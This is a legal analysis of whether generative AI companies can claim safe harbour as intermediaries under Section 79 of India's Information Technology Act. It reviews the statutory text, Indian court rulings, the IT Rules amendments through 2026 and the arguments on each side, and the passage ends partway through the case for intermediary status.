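# Section 79 safe harbour and whether generative AI providers are intermediaries in India

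## What Section 79 protects and how courts have read it

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) protects online intermediaries from liability for other people's content if they meet certain conditions. Lawyers call this protection safe harbour. An intermediary is a go-between, such as an internet provider, a search engine or a website that hosts what its users post. The current version of the section took effect in October 2009, long before companies offered the public software that writes its own answers. Whether such a company can rely on Section 79 is still an open question in Indian law.

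Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a named doctor, and the chatbot falsely replies that a court convicted her of fraud. If a stranger had posted that claim on a social network, the doctor could have sued the stranger, and the network could have pleaded Section 79. But no stranger posted this claim, the user only asked a question, and the company that runs the chatbot may never have seen the answer. If the company was handling somebody else's information, safe harbour is at least arguable; otherwise, the statement is the company's own and the company is responsible for it.

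### Intermediary and originator

Under Section 2(1)(w) of the *Information Technology Act, 2000* (Income Tax Department, 2000), a person is an intermediary "with respect to any particular electronic records" if that person receives, stores or transmits the record on behalf of someone else, or provides any service with respect to it. The definition's examples include telecom, network, internet and web-hosting providers, search engines, payment and auction sites, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. Parliament adopted this wording in the *Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008* (CaseMine, 2009).

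The words "any particular" mean that whether a company is an intermediary depends on the record in question. A newspaper that hosts readers' comments on its website may be an intermediary for the comments, but it cannot be one for its own editorials. Similarly, a search company is not an intermediary in everything it does just because the list includes search engines, a point that later counted against Google in court.

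Section 2(1)(za) defines the other role, the originator, as a person who sends, generates, stores or transmits an electronic message to someone else, or who causes this to happen. The definition excludes intermediaries, so nobody can be both for the same message. The roles are easy to assign on a social network, where the person who writes the post is the originator and the network is the intermediary. The doctor's case is harder because the company's system generated the sentence, but the user's question caused it to do so. Lawyers have argued over the words "generates" and "causes" since 2023.

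### The immunity and its conditions

Section 79(1) grants the immunity. According to Indian Kanoon's *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000), an intermediary is not liable for "any third party information, data, or communication link" that it hosts or makes available. This immunity applies despite any other law, subject to the rest of the section.

The Act explains "third party information" as "any information dealt with by an intermediary in his capacity as an intermediary", not simply as information that somebody else wrote. This explanation is circular, because information only counts as third-party if the company handling it is already an intermediary. A company therefore cannot prove that it is an intermediary by pointing to the third-party information it handles. Its status depends instead on Section 2(1)(w), which requires it to act on behalf of another person.

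Section 79(2) then sets the conditions. Clause (a) covers a service that does no more than provide access to a communication system over which third parties' information travels, or on which it is temporarily stored or hosted. A broadband provider is the plain example. Clause (b) is the alternative, and it consists of three things the intermediary must not do:

- It must not initiate the transmission. When a user presses "post", the user has initiated it.
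- It must not select the receiver. On an open website, whoever chooses to visit the page is the receiver.
- It must not select or modify the information in the transmission. The words of the post have to remain the user's.

Clause (c) requires due diligence and compliance with any guidelines the central government prescribes. The government has used this clause to make safe harbour conditional on its rules, first in 2011 and then in 2021, when it imposed a much longer list of duties.

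The drafting leaves some doubt about how the clauses fit together, since there is an "or" between (a) and (b) but no linking word before (c). In *Amazon Seller Services Pvt. Ltd. Vs Amway India Enterprises Pvt. Ltd. Ors* (2020), the Delhi High Court read the clauses as requiring an intermediary to satisfy (c) and either (a) or (b). A company that only provides access relies on (a), while one that provides further services must pass the three tests in (b).

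Section 79(3) can remove immunity even from an intermediary that meets these conditions. Under clause (a), an intermediary loses immunity if it conspired in the unlawful act, or abetted, aided or induced it. Under clause (b), it loses immunity if it receives "actual knowledge", or a government notification, that someone is using material on its systems to commit an unlawful act, and then fails to take the material down promptly while preserving the evidence.

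### What a claimant must still prove

An intermediary does not break the law merely by failing one of these conditions, although commentary often treats the loss of safe harbour as the penalty. In *My Space Inc. vs Super Cassettes Industries Ltd* (2016), the Delhi High Court described Section 79 as "an affirmative defence and not a blanket immunity from liability", and noted that it lists no penalties for non-compliance. A defendant raises an affirmative defence once there is a case to answer. In 2020 the same court criticised the companies suing Amazon for trying to enforce Section 79 against the platforms without first showing that the platforms had violated some right of theirs.

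Even if the company that owns the chatbot has no safe harbour, the doctor must still prove her case. In a civil defamation claim, she would have to show that the statement refers to her, that it harms her reputation, and that the company is responsible for communicating it to someone else. The company could raise the ordinary defences. A copyright owner would have to prove infringement, and a prosecutor would have to prove every element of the offence, including any required state of mind.

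Safe harbour is still valuable because it spares a company from having to defend the content on its merits, perhaps for millions of outputs that no employee has read.

### *Shreya Singhal* and "actual knowledge"

For some years, Section 79(3)(b) was the weakest part of the safe harbour, because it was unclear what gave an intermediary actual knowledge. The government's first guidelines made matters worse. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *The Information Technology (Intermediaries guidelines) Rules, 2011* (2011), notified on 11 April that year, required intermediaries to tell users not to post several broad classes of material, including anything "grossly harmful", "blasphemous", "disparaging" or defamatory. Under Rule 3(4), an intermediary that learned of such material, whether by itself or from a signed complaint by an affected person, had to act within 36 hours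 to disable it.

A private complaint was therefore enough to put a platform's immunity at risk. Platforms lost very little by removing a lawful post, but might have to defend an unlawful one in court if they kept it up. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) points to research, some of it from India, in which platforms of all sizes often complied with invalid demands. According to one early study it cites, most such demands came from businesses trying to harm competitors.

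The Supreme Court took up the problem in *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015). The case is best known for striking down Section 66A of the IT Act, which had made "grossly offensive" online messages a crime, but the petitioners also challenged Section 79(3)(b) and the 2011 guidelines. The Court upheld both but interpreted them narrowly, which Indian lawyers call reading down. Actual knowledge now meant knowledge of a court order directing the intermediary to remove the material. A notification from the government or its agency remained the other trigger for removal. The Court read down Rule 3(4) in the same way, so a complaint from an aggrieved person was no longer enough.

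The Court thought it would be very difficult for companies such as Google and Facebook, which receive millions of requests, to decide which were legitimate. It also required that an order or notification fall within Article 19(2) of the Constitution, which lists the grounds on which the state may restrict free speech. These include public order, the security of the state, decency or morality, contempt of court, incitement to an offence, and defamation.

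Defamation is on the list, so the doctor could seek an order against a post about her on a social network. Until she had one, her letter of complaint would not give the network actual knowledge under Section 79(3)(b). In the MySpace case, the Delhi High Court relied on the absence of copyright from the list. It confined the court-order requirement to the speech restrictions in Article 19(2) and held that a specific notice from the owner is enough for copyright.

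The ruling also drew criticism from people who agreed with its aim. Deepak (2015), in *India intermediary liability regime a historic opportunity missed by the Supreme Court*, accepted that platforms should not judge content, but objected that the second trigger gives that power to the executive. X Corp, the owner of the social network X, raised this objection again when it asked the Karnataka High Court to declare that Section 79(3)(b) gives officials no authority to issue blocking orders, according to the judgment on Indian Kanoon. A single judge dismissed its petition in September 2025.

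### Active and passive intermediaries

*Shreya Singhal* concerned platforms that hosted other people's words and were slow to remove them. In a separate line of cases, courts, nearly always the Delhi High Court, have considered how much a company may do with material before it stops being an intermediary. This second question is more relevant to generative AI. Most of the rulings came at an interim stage, so they give a prima facie view that the court may revise after a trial.

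The MySpace litigation began in 2008, when Super Cassettes, the music company also known as T-Series, sued over songs that users had uploaded without a licence. A single judge ordered MySpace to stop hosting any of the company's works, including future ones. Super Cassettes argued that MySpace was not a neutral host because it altered the files, placed advertisements around them and took a licence from its users to do so. It also relied on a proviso in Section 81 of the IT Act that preserves the rights of copyright owners.

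On appeal, two judges of the Delhi High Court rejected both arguments and set the order aside. They held that the proviso does not prevent an intermediary from pleading safe harbour in a copyright case. On Section 79(2)(b), they found that users initiated the sharing, that anyone with internet access could be the receiver, and that an automatic process changed the format of the files but not their content. They left the question of how automatic the process was for trial. In the meantime, Super Cassettes had to identify particular works and their locations on the site, and MySpace had to remove them within 36 hours.

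Two remarks in the judgment apply beyond music. The judges described MySpace as running a platform "without adding or contributing any information on its own", and said copyright owners could still act against intermediaries that themselves post infringing content. Automation helped MySpace because its users supplied the songs, and the judges did not have to consider software that composes the content.

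In November 2018 a single judge of the same court, Justice Prathiba M. Singh, took a stricter approach. The shoemaker Christian Louboutin had sued Darveys.com, a luxury goods site, for using its trademarks without permission. According to Goenka (2018) in *Case Analysis*, the judge ruled that an e-commerce platform cannot rely on Section 79 if it takes an "active role" in helping others infringe intellectual property. WILMap, Stanford's database of intermediary liability law, reports that she listed 26 services a platform might provide, to distinguish an active intermediary from a mere conduit. The law firm Khurana & Khurana quotes the judgment as reserving safe harbour for "mere conduits or passive transmitters". Theiresult was milder than the reasoning, as Darveys could go on selling the shoes if it ensured they were genuine, according to The Fashion Law's *Indian e-Commerce Aggregator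 May Sell Louboutin Products*.

This test is difficult to support because Section 79 uses neither "active" nor "passive". Two Delhi High Court judges made this point in January 2020, when they set aside interim orders on appeals by Amazon, Snapdeal and Cloudtail. Amway and other direct-selling companies had won the orders after objecting to the online sale of their products without their consent. The judge below had called Amazon "a massive facilitator" with an active role in sales. The appeal judges could not find "any distinction between passive and active intermediaries" in Section 79, and they noted that an earlier appeal had already disapproved of the reasoning in the Louboutin case. They took the provisional view that a marketplace does not lose its protection by providing storage, packing and delivery, since the definition of an intermediary allows for such services.

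The outcome depended on the three tests in clause (b). The platforms argued that the customer initiates the transaction by clicking the button, and that platforms neither choose the buyer nor alter the order. The judges accepted that a platform would satisfy the clause if the customer alone made the choices and the platform left them unchanged. Deciding whether these companies worked that way would require a trial.

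The judgment is less consistent on due diligence. The judges listed clause (c) among the conditions but declined to agree that platforms would lose safe harbour if they failed to meet it. The most likely explanation is that they took a narrow view of the duty, because they also remarked that it consists of publishing the required policies and that enforcing them "is another matter". That remark concerned the 2011 guidelines, so it offers only weak support for arguments under the more demanding rules that replaced them.

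After the Amway ruling, the Delhi High Court still considered whether an intermediary had played an active role. In 2022 it held that Flipkart, another marketplace, was immune from criminal prosecution over counterfeit goods sold by third parties. JURIST's *India high court rules online intermediaries immune from criminal prosecution* (2022) quotes the court as saying that an intermediary has protection "unless an active role is disclosed in the commission of the offences". "Active" has a narrower meaning here than in the Louboutin test. It refers to taking part in the crime, which is close to what Section 79(3)(a) already provides, and does not include the services a company offers to sellers.

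Google fared worse in *Google LLC v DRS Logistics*, decided in August 2023 and available from WIPO, the UN intellectual property agency. DRS, a packing and moving company, complained that rivals were bidding for its trademarks as keywords in Google's advertising programme so that their advertisements appeared in searches for DRS. Google argued that it was an intermediary, but two judges disagreed as far as its advertising was concerned, because Google suggested keywords to advertisers, in effect sold them the use of the trademarks, and selected who would see the advertisements. They found that Google was "not a passive intermediary" and "runs an advertisement business, of which it has pervasive control". They also noted that Google had not allowed trademarks as keywords before 2004, and attributed the change to a wish for more revenue.

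The ruling is hard to reconcile with the Amway judgment on one point. The judges wrote that the exemption is unavailable to an intermediary whose function goes beyond providing access, which treats clause (a) as a requirement for every intermediary and leaves clause (b) with little effect. They did not address Amway's reading in their discussion of Section 79. Both cases were decided by two-judge benches, so neither bench could overrule the other.

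However, the result in *DRS* does not depend on that passage, because the judges provisionally found that Google selected the receiver, which breaches clause (b) on any reading. They also did not accept that Google could sell the use of keywords and then describe the data as belonging to third parties. This reasoning fits the record-by-record definition of an intermediary, under which the same company may have safe harbour for its ordinary search results but not for a business it controls on the same page.

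This did not make Google liable for every keyword, because the judges held that using a trademark as a keyword is not in itself an infringement. DRS would have to show something more, such as a real likelihood of confusion. In December 2023 the judges applied the same rule to the travel company MakeMyTrip's complaint about its competitor Booking.com, in a judgment also available on WIPO's website. They thought it unlikely that anyone would confuse the two companies' services, and rejected the lower court's provisional finding of infringement.

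## How the IT Rules made the protection depend on compliance

The government can rewrite the guidelines it prescribes under Section 79(2)(c) without a new Act of Parliament. The current set is the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021*, usually called the IT Rules. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued them in February 2021 to replace the 2011 guidelines, and amended them in October 2022, April 2023, October 2025 and February 2026.

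Under Rule 7, an intermediary that fails to observe the Rules loses its immunity under Section 79(1) and becomes liable to punishment under any law in force. The punishment clause creates no new offence, so a prosecutor or claimant still has to prove a case under some other law.

Rule 7 does not specify how much protection an intermediary loses. If a social network misses the deadline for appointing a compliance officer, on a literal reading it loses its immunity for every post on the site, including posts unrelated to the vacancy. A court could instead limit the loss to content connected with the breach, which would fit better with the Act's definition of an intermediary, since that definition applies to each record separately.

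### From informing users to stopping them

Rule 3 requires every intermediary to publish its terms of use, remove unlawful material after a court order or government notice, help investigators, and appoint a grievance officer to handle complaints. Since the 2022 amendment, users who disagree with that officer can appeal to committees that the government set up, as ministers told the upper house of Parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024).

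Rule 4 adds duties for "significant social media intermediaries", which are social networks and messaging services with more than five million registered users in India. They must appoint a chief compliance officer who lives in India and can be held liable if the company neglects its due diligence. They also need a resident grievance officer and a contact person whom the police can reach at all hours, and they must produce a compliance report every month. Large messaging services must be able to identify the first originator of a message when the authorities lawfully demand it in serious cases. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* warns that this may harm users' privacy.

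The most important change for generative AI is in Rule 3(1)(b), which lists material that users may not post, such as obscene images, impersonation and copyright infringement. In 2021 an intermediary only had to inform users of the list. The 2022 amendment required it to make reasonable efforts to cause users not to post such material, and the 2023 amendment added that it must also make reasonable efforts "by itself". This wording is hard to reconcile with the Delhi High Court's remark in the Amway case that due diligence required intermediaries to publish policies but not to enforce them.

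In its 2022 amendment, MeitY also deleted the words "defamatory" and "libellous" from the list, leaving courts to decide what is defamatory. The narrower list affects the doctor whom the chatbot falsely called a convicted fraudster. It still covers misinformation, but only if someone communicates it "knowingly and intentionally", which is hard to apply to a statement that software composed. The doctor could rely on the final category, information that violates any law.

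### Who decides that an intermediary has lost immunity

Neither Section 79 nor Rule 7 gives ministers or officials a procedure for withdrawing safe harbour, though they often speak as if they could. Instead, when somebody sues or prosecutes a company over particular content and the company pleads Section 79, a court decides whether it met the conditions.

Twitter, now X, was the first large test. In July 2021 MeitY told the Delhi High Court in an affidavit that the company had not appointed the officers required by Rule 4 and had therefore lost its immunity. In August the government told the court that Twitter had made the appointments. The affidavit stated only the government's legal position, and the court did not need to rule on it after the government changed its stance.

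Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, then received two warnings in August 2026. A parliamentary committee told the company it could lose safe harbour unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for the brief removal of a video by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). Neither Section 79 nor the Rules makes immunity depend on an apology, and a committee cannot add that condition.

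The other warning, that safe harbour would not protect anyone involved in violations concerning child sexual abuse material, has more basis in the statute. It came from unnamed government sources quoted in The New Indian Express' *Safe harbour won’t cover CSAM violations* (2026). In July the government had ordered Meta to disable Instagram advertisements that allegedly promoted such material, and MeitY had sent similar warnings to X, YouTube and Telegram in October 2023. Section 79(3) removes immunity from an intermediary that ignores a valid notice or aids the crime, but a court would have to find that it had done so.

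In *DRS*, the court made a finding of this kind against Google. After hearing Google's defence, it took a prima facie view about one advertising programme. Government warnings can still change what companies do, because few would want to find out in court, perhaps years later, whether the ministry was right.

### *X Corp* and the Sahyog portal

The government also shapes compliance through takedown notices. Rule 3(1)(d) sets out what an intermediary must do once a court order or government notice gives it actual knowledge of unlawful content. Officials send many of these notices through Sahyog, an online portal. X challenged the arrangement in the Karnataka High Court.

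X argued that the government could order takedowns only under Section 69A of the IT Act, according to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*. Section 69A is a separate power to block content on grounds such as national security and public order, under a procedure set out in 2009 rules. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) describes Section 79 and Rule 3(1)(d) together as a parallel mechanism. Rule 3(1)(d) is broader than Section 69A because it also covers defamation, contempt of court and decency. The government replied that Section 79(3)(b) affects only an intermediary's safe harbour status, according to Legal Service India's *Indian Court Rejects X’s Plea to Quash Content-Removal Rules*. On this view, a notice does not compel removal, but a platform that ignores it loses its immunity and may be held liable for the content.

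Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025. According to SCC Online, he held that Sahyog was a "mere facilitation mechanism" and that Rule 3(1)(d) was neither arbitrary nor beyond the powers the Act gives. *Due Diligence over Due Process?*, by Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey, says the decision treats the rule as a valid due diligence obligation. The judge also held that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke the free speech rights in Article 19.

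His treatment of *Shreya Singhal* matters most for later rules. He cautioned against relying on it too heavily because the Supreme Court had been dealing with the 2011 guidelines, and he considered that the 2021 Rules needed their own interpretation (Bose, 2025, *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil*).

That reasoning goes too far if it means that *Shreya Singhal* no longer governs actual knowledge. The Supreme Court interpreted Section 79(3)(b) itself as well as the guidelines, and the government cannot undo an interpretation of the Act by replacing the rules. The judge did not need to go so far to uphold notices from officials, because *Shreya Singhal* had kept government notifications as a trigger, though only on the grounds in Article 19(2). Rule 3(1)(d) lists most of those grounds but adds the wider category of "any information which is prohibited under any law".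 The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* accuses the judgment of "paying lip service to Article 19's limits".

A month later, MeitY tightened the procedure with the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), in force from 15 November 2025. A notice must now come from an officer of at least Joint Secretary rank, or a Director where there is no Joint Secretary. A police notice must come from at least a Deputy Inspector General. The officer must identify the law, the unlawful act and the exact location of the content, and a more senior official reviews all notices monthly. The Press Information Bureau's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) says the new "reasoned intimation" brings the rule into line with the Act's requirement of actual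 knowledge. These are real safeguards, but the review stays inside the government, and the amendment kept the rule's wide closing words.

X appealed and told the court that it had received 29,118 government removal requests between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, or about 91%, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. X offered the figures to rebut the judge's finding that it meant to defy Indian law.

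The appeal has not produced a ruling. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reports that the government asked the Supreme Court to take over four cases about Sahyog from the Karnataka and Bombay High Courts, and that the Court stayed them in the meantime. The government wants the Supreme Court to decide whether Section 79(3)(b) is constitutional, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die* reports that after the stay, the Bombay High Court indefinitely adjourned the petitions of comedian Kunal Kamra and lawyer Haresh Jagtiani.

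The stay stops the challenges but leaves the portal running. In a separate case, X asked the Gujarat High Court on 14 August 2026 to modify a direction to join Sahyog, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

### The February 2026 amendment

MeitY first added provisions on AI-generated media to the Rules on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February. Its *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) covers "synthetically generated information", which means audio, visual or audio-visual material created or altered by computer so that it appears real, and that depicts a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for the real thing. Deepfakes, such as realistic fake videos of real people, are an example.

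The definition leaves out routine or good-faith editing that does not materially change the meaning, good-faith preparation of documents and teaching materials that does not produce a false record, and tools used only to improve things like accessibility or translation. It also leaves out text, so the chatbot's written claim about the doctor's conviction would not qualify, though a fabricated video of her in handcuffs probably would. The draft of October 2025 referred to "information" without limiting it to sound and images, so the final definition is narrower in this respect, although it is longer and SpicyIP's *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (2026) describes it as significantly expanded.

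The new Rule 3(3) applies when an intermediary offers a computer resource that may enable users to create or share such material. The intermediary must use reasonable technical measures to stop users from making anything unlawful with it. The rule names child sexual abuse material, intimate images published without consent, false documents, material about obtaining weapons or explosives, and deceptive depictions of real people or events.

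The intermediary must give lawful synthetic material a prominent label or, for audio, a spoken notice at the start. As far as is technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata in the file, including a unique identifier for the system that made the material. It must not let users remove the label or the metadata.

Rule 4(1A) also requires large social networks, before they publish an upload, to ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the material if it is synthetic. A network that knowingly permits synthetic material that breaks the Rules has failed in its due diligence and may lose its immunity under Rule 7.

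The amendment also shortened deadlines, and the shorter deadlines apply to ordinary content as well as synthetic material:

| What the intermediary receives | Before 20 February 2026 | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or reasoned government notice to remove content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A general complaint from a user | 15 days | 7 days |
| A complaint seeking removal of most kinds of material prohibited by Rule 3(1)(b) | 72 hours | 36 hours |
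| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |

Three hours leaves little time to question a notice, even one that the recipient thinks is unlawful.

Some later press coverage caused confusion about whether these deadlines were in force. On 6 August 2026, The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) described the three-hour limit as part of a draft open for consultation. The article was almost certainly describing the rules already gazetted in February, because its deadlines and labelling duties match them and an embedded post from the news agency ANI quotes MeitY as saying that the time limit "has been reduced". In a separate draft on 21 April, the government proposed that labels should stay visible for the whole duration of synthetic visual content, according to Chronicle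 India's *Centre Moots Stricter Rules for AI-Generated Content in Draft IT Rules*.

### Whether the new wording makes AI companies intermediaries

Rule 3(3) gives AI companies an argument that they can claim safe harbour. It applies to an "intermediary" that offers tools for generating content, and it requires metadata that identifies "the computer resource of the intermediary used to create" the material. The rule seems aimed at companies that run image generators. If they were not intermediaries, they would escape the labelling rules, and MeitY is very unlikely to have wanted that.

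The amendment also treats the user as the person controlling the tool. Intermediaries must warn users that they may face punishment for "directing, instructing or otherwise causing" the tool to make unlawful synthetic material. An AI company could compare this wording with the Act's definition of an originator, which includes a person who causes a message to be generated. If the user is the originator, the company has a stronger claim to be an intermediary.

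However, the rule begins with the words "Where an intermediary offers", so it applies only to a company that is already an intermediary. It does not make every company that offers a generative AI tool an intermediary. Rule 3(3) would still have a purpose on this reading, because it would bind social networks that host their users' posts and also offer image generators or face-altering filters. Such a company could be an intermediary for the posts but not for the images its own system makes.

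Rule 2(1B), another part of the amendment, supports the narrower reading. It provides that an intermediary that removes content under the Rules, including with automated tools, does not breach the conditions in Section 79(2)(a) or (b). Without this provision, someone might argue that a platform that filters content is selecting or modifying it. The amendment has no similar provision for generating content, even though generating content raises the same difficulty more seriously.

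The wording is therefore some evidence that MeitY regards AI tool providers as intermediaries, but it does not establish that they are. The evidence is weaker still for chatbots that only write text, because Rule 3(3) does not cover their answers.

### The objection that the Rules go beyond the Act

Even if MeitY intended to bring every AI company within the Rules, it may lack the power. Rules are delegated legislation, so they can fill in the details of an Act but cannot contradict or enlarge it. The gazette notification relies on Section 87 of the IT Act, which lets the government make rules to carry out the Act, including the guidelines for intermediaries under Section 79(2). A guideline for intermediaries cannot change the Act's definition of an intermediary in Section 2(1)(w).

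Critics have made the same objection to many of the duties. JURIST counted seventeen petitions against the 2021 Rules before the Delhi High Court in October 2025. A related objection has succeeded at least once. In September 2024, in another case brought by Kamra, the Bombay High Court struck down a clause from the 2023 amendment that would have let a government fact-check unit identify false information about the government's business.

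In *X Corp*, the government argued that the Rules merely set the terms of a benefit, and that Parliament had authorised it to set them. The Karnataka High Court accepted this argument for Rule 3(1)(d). The argument is a good one for conditions related to due diligence, such as a complaints procedure, although a platform with millions of posts has little freedom to give up the benefit. It does not help an AI company prove that it qualifies for the benefit in the first place. Parliament could settle whether AI companies qualify by amending the Act.

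## The first debate over chatbots and the definition of an intermediary, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 and 2024, Indian ministers mostly discussed AI as a problem for existing platforms. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI, according to *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a study for the research centre Carnegie India. That year MeitY also presented plans for a Digital India Act to replace the IT Act. The plans included an updated framework for intermediaries, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). The ministry did not circulate a draft, so officials had to work with the existing law.

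The government first applied the IT Rules to AI over deepfakes. On 26 December 2023 MeitY sent intermediaries an advisory on AI-generated misinformation. The junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said it set out agreed procedures to stop users from breaching Rule 3(1)(b), according to FinTech BizNews' *Comply With IT Rules, Intermediaries Advised* (2023). Lokmat Times quoted him saying that "all intermediaries are accountable under law" for users' safety and trust. In February 2024 the government told the upper house of parliament that intermediaries would lose safe harbour if they failed in their duties under the IT Rules, including the prompt removal of deepfakes (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

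These statements assume a platform whose users upload content. They are harder to apply to a company whose own model writes the answer.

### The March 2024 advisories

On 1 March 2024, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) told companies to make sure that AI on their systems did not let users share unlawful content, and that their systems did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. Companies needed the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" models to Indian users, and had to label the output as possibly unreliable. They had 15 days to report what they had done.

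Another paragraph covered any intermediary that "through its software" lets people create synthetic text, audio or video that could serve as misinformation. MeitY advised such intermediaries to attach a label or metadata to that content that could identify the system used, or the user and the "creator or first originator" of the misinformation. The advisory covered text, which the 2026 amendment left out. It also treated a company that supplies generating software as an intermediary, without explaining why. MeitY addressed it to "intermediaries or platforms", but the Act does not define "platform", so a company that offered only a chatbot could not tell from the advisory which of the two it was.

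Start-ups objected strongly to the permission requirement, and on 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory. The second version dropped the need for permission but kept the labelling, according to the law firm Saraf and Partners. It also dropped the 15-day report, as the compliance firm Lexplosion notes. The news site Udayavani quotes a paragraph it kept, about intermediaries whose software generates content. MeitY reportedly sent the new version to eight large services, which Mondaq lists as Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat. The list included Google and Microsoft, which had their own chatbots, but not OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

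Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treats the withdrawal as evidence of the government's agility. But an official told Mohanty and Sahu that the first advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. If that is right, the advisory is poor evidence of how the ministry understood the definition of an intermediary.

Neither advisory was binding, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that advisories in general are not binding rules under Indian law, though they offer some insight into the government's approach. Section 79(2)(c) refers to guidelines that the government prescribes, and the Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules. A company that ignored the advice on labels would therefore not have lost safe harbour for that reason alone, although it could have lost it by breaching the IT Rules. MeitY also could not make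 a company an intermediary by addressing it as one.

### From the January 2025 report to the November 2025 Guidelines

A subcommittee that MeitY set up in November 2023 under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, was the first official body to doubt that AI companies have safe harbour. In its January 2025 report, the subcommittee noted that providers of AI systems and deployers (businesses that put such a system to use, whether or not they built it) cannot claim safe harbour "by default", because in many scenarios they "select or modify the content", according to Hindustan Times (2025). The subcommittee made no recommendation on the point. A summary on Creative First lists safe harbour among the areas where the subcommittee called for a policy position first.

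MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, seemed less concerned. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, he said that same month that existing law was enough to handle AI intermediaries and that the ministry was in no hurry over the Digital India Act. Calling the companies "AI intermediaries" assumes that they qualify as intermediaries.

In November 2025 MeitY published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, with a foreword by Krishnan. The drafting committee wrote that the IT Act "requires an update in relation to how digital entities are classified". The committee called the Act's definition of an intermediary broad, but thought it unclear whether the wording covers AI that can "generate data based on user prompts or even autonomously".

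The committee also doubted that such systems could meet the conditions in Section 79(2). It wrote that the immunity appeared not to apply to "many types of AI systems that generate or modify content". A company might fall within the definition of an intermediary and still fail these conditions, in which case it would have an intermediary's duties without the immunity.

The committee saw no need for a separate AI law, but recommended amending the IT Act to clarify how it classifies AI systems, what obligations apply to them and how liability may arise. The Press Information Bureau (2025) described the Guidelines as "a foundational reference" for policymakers, researchers and industry. The Guidelines do not bind courts, and the committee's recommendation to amend the Act does not settle what the Act currently means.

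Weeks earlier, MeitY had published the draft that became the February 2026 amendment, which placed duties on intermediaries that offer AI tools. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, objected that the ministry was regulating AI through rules written for platforms. The draft is difficult to reconcile with the Guidelines. The main penalty for breaking the IT Rules is the loss of immunity, which would not deter a company that never had immunity.

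### The case against intermediary status

Lawyers who doubt that a chatbot company is an intermediary usually begin with the definition's reference to electronic records. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, read Section 2(1)(w) as covering what a company does with electronic records that already exist. A chatbot's answer does not exist until the model generates it, so on this reading no third party supplied it.

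The company could reply that the definition does not contain the word "pre-existing". Once the answer exists, the company transmits it to the user and often stores it in the chat history. It may well be an intermediary when it stores the conversation. But a newspaper also stores and transmits its own articles without becoming an intermediary for them, so the company still has to show that it handled the sentence for someone else.

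The law firm Khaitan & Co (2025) considers it questionable whether the definition covers models that generate data from prompts. The main obstacle to including them is the phrase "on behalf of another person". A company can argue that it acts on the user's behalf because the user gave the instruction and wanted the result. This is a good argument for some tasks, such as translating a letter the user wrote, where the company is handling the user's message. But the person who asked about the doctor had no message to pass on. Although answering a customer's question does something for the customer, it is not the same as acting on the customer's behalf.

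The remaining objection, which the January 2025 subcommittee raised, is that the model selects or modifies the information. According to a Chambers practice guide, a platform using AI may be an intermediary, depending on the use, but AI-generated content is unlikely to pass this part of the test. The guide describes this as a test of "editorial control", which is looser than the statute. This part of section 79(2)(b) covers only whether the intermediary selected or modified the information in the transmission.

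An AI company could reply by relying on the MySpace case, but the automatic process there changed only the format of the songs, whereas a model determines the content. The company could also argue that a model composing a new sentence modifies nothing, because there is no original. That argument weakens the company's position, since it concedes that the user supplied none of the words.

Some commentators rely on the law's purpose instead. Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *Section 79 Safe Harbour and AI Platforms* says that people imagined the internet as "a passive pipe" when Parliament drafted the provision. Like the distinction between active and passive intermediaries, this argument has no basis in the wording of Section 79. The definition of an intermediary also names auction sites and marketplaces, which do much more than carry data.

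### The case for it

The best support for the other side comes from the statute and MeitY's own documents. The March 2024 advisory distinguished the intermediary that supplies the software from the "creator or first originator" of the misinformation. An AI company can add that under the Act an originator includes someone who causes a message to be generated, and that a chatbot generates nothing until the user enters a prompt. This helps with the first test in Section 79(2)(b), because the user arguably initiates the transmission. It also helps with the second, which concerns who selects the receiver, because the answer goes to the person who asked.

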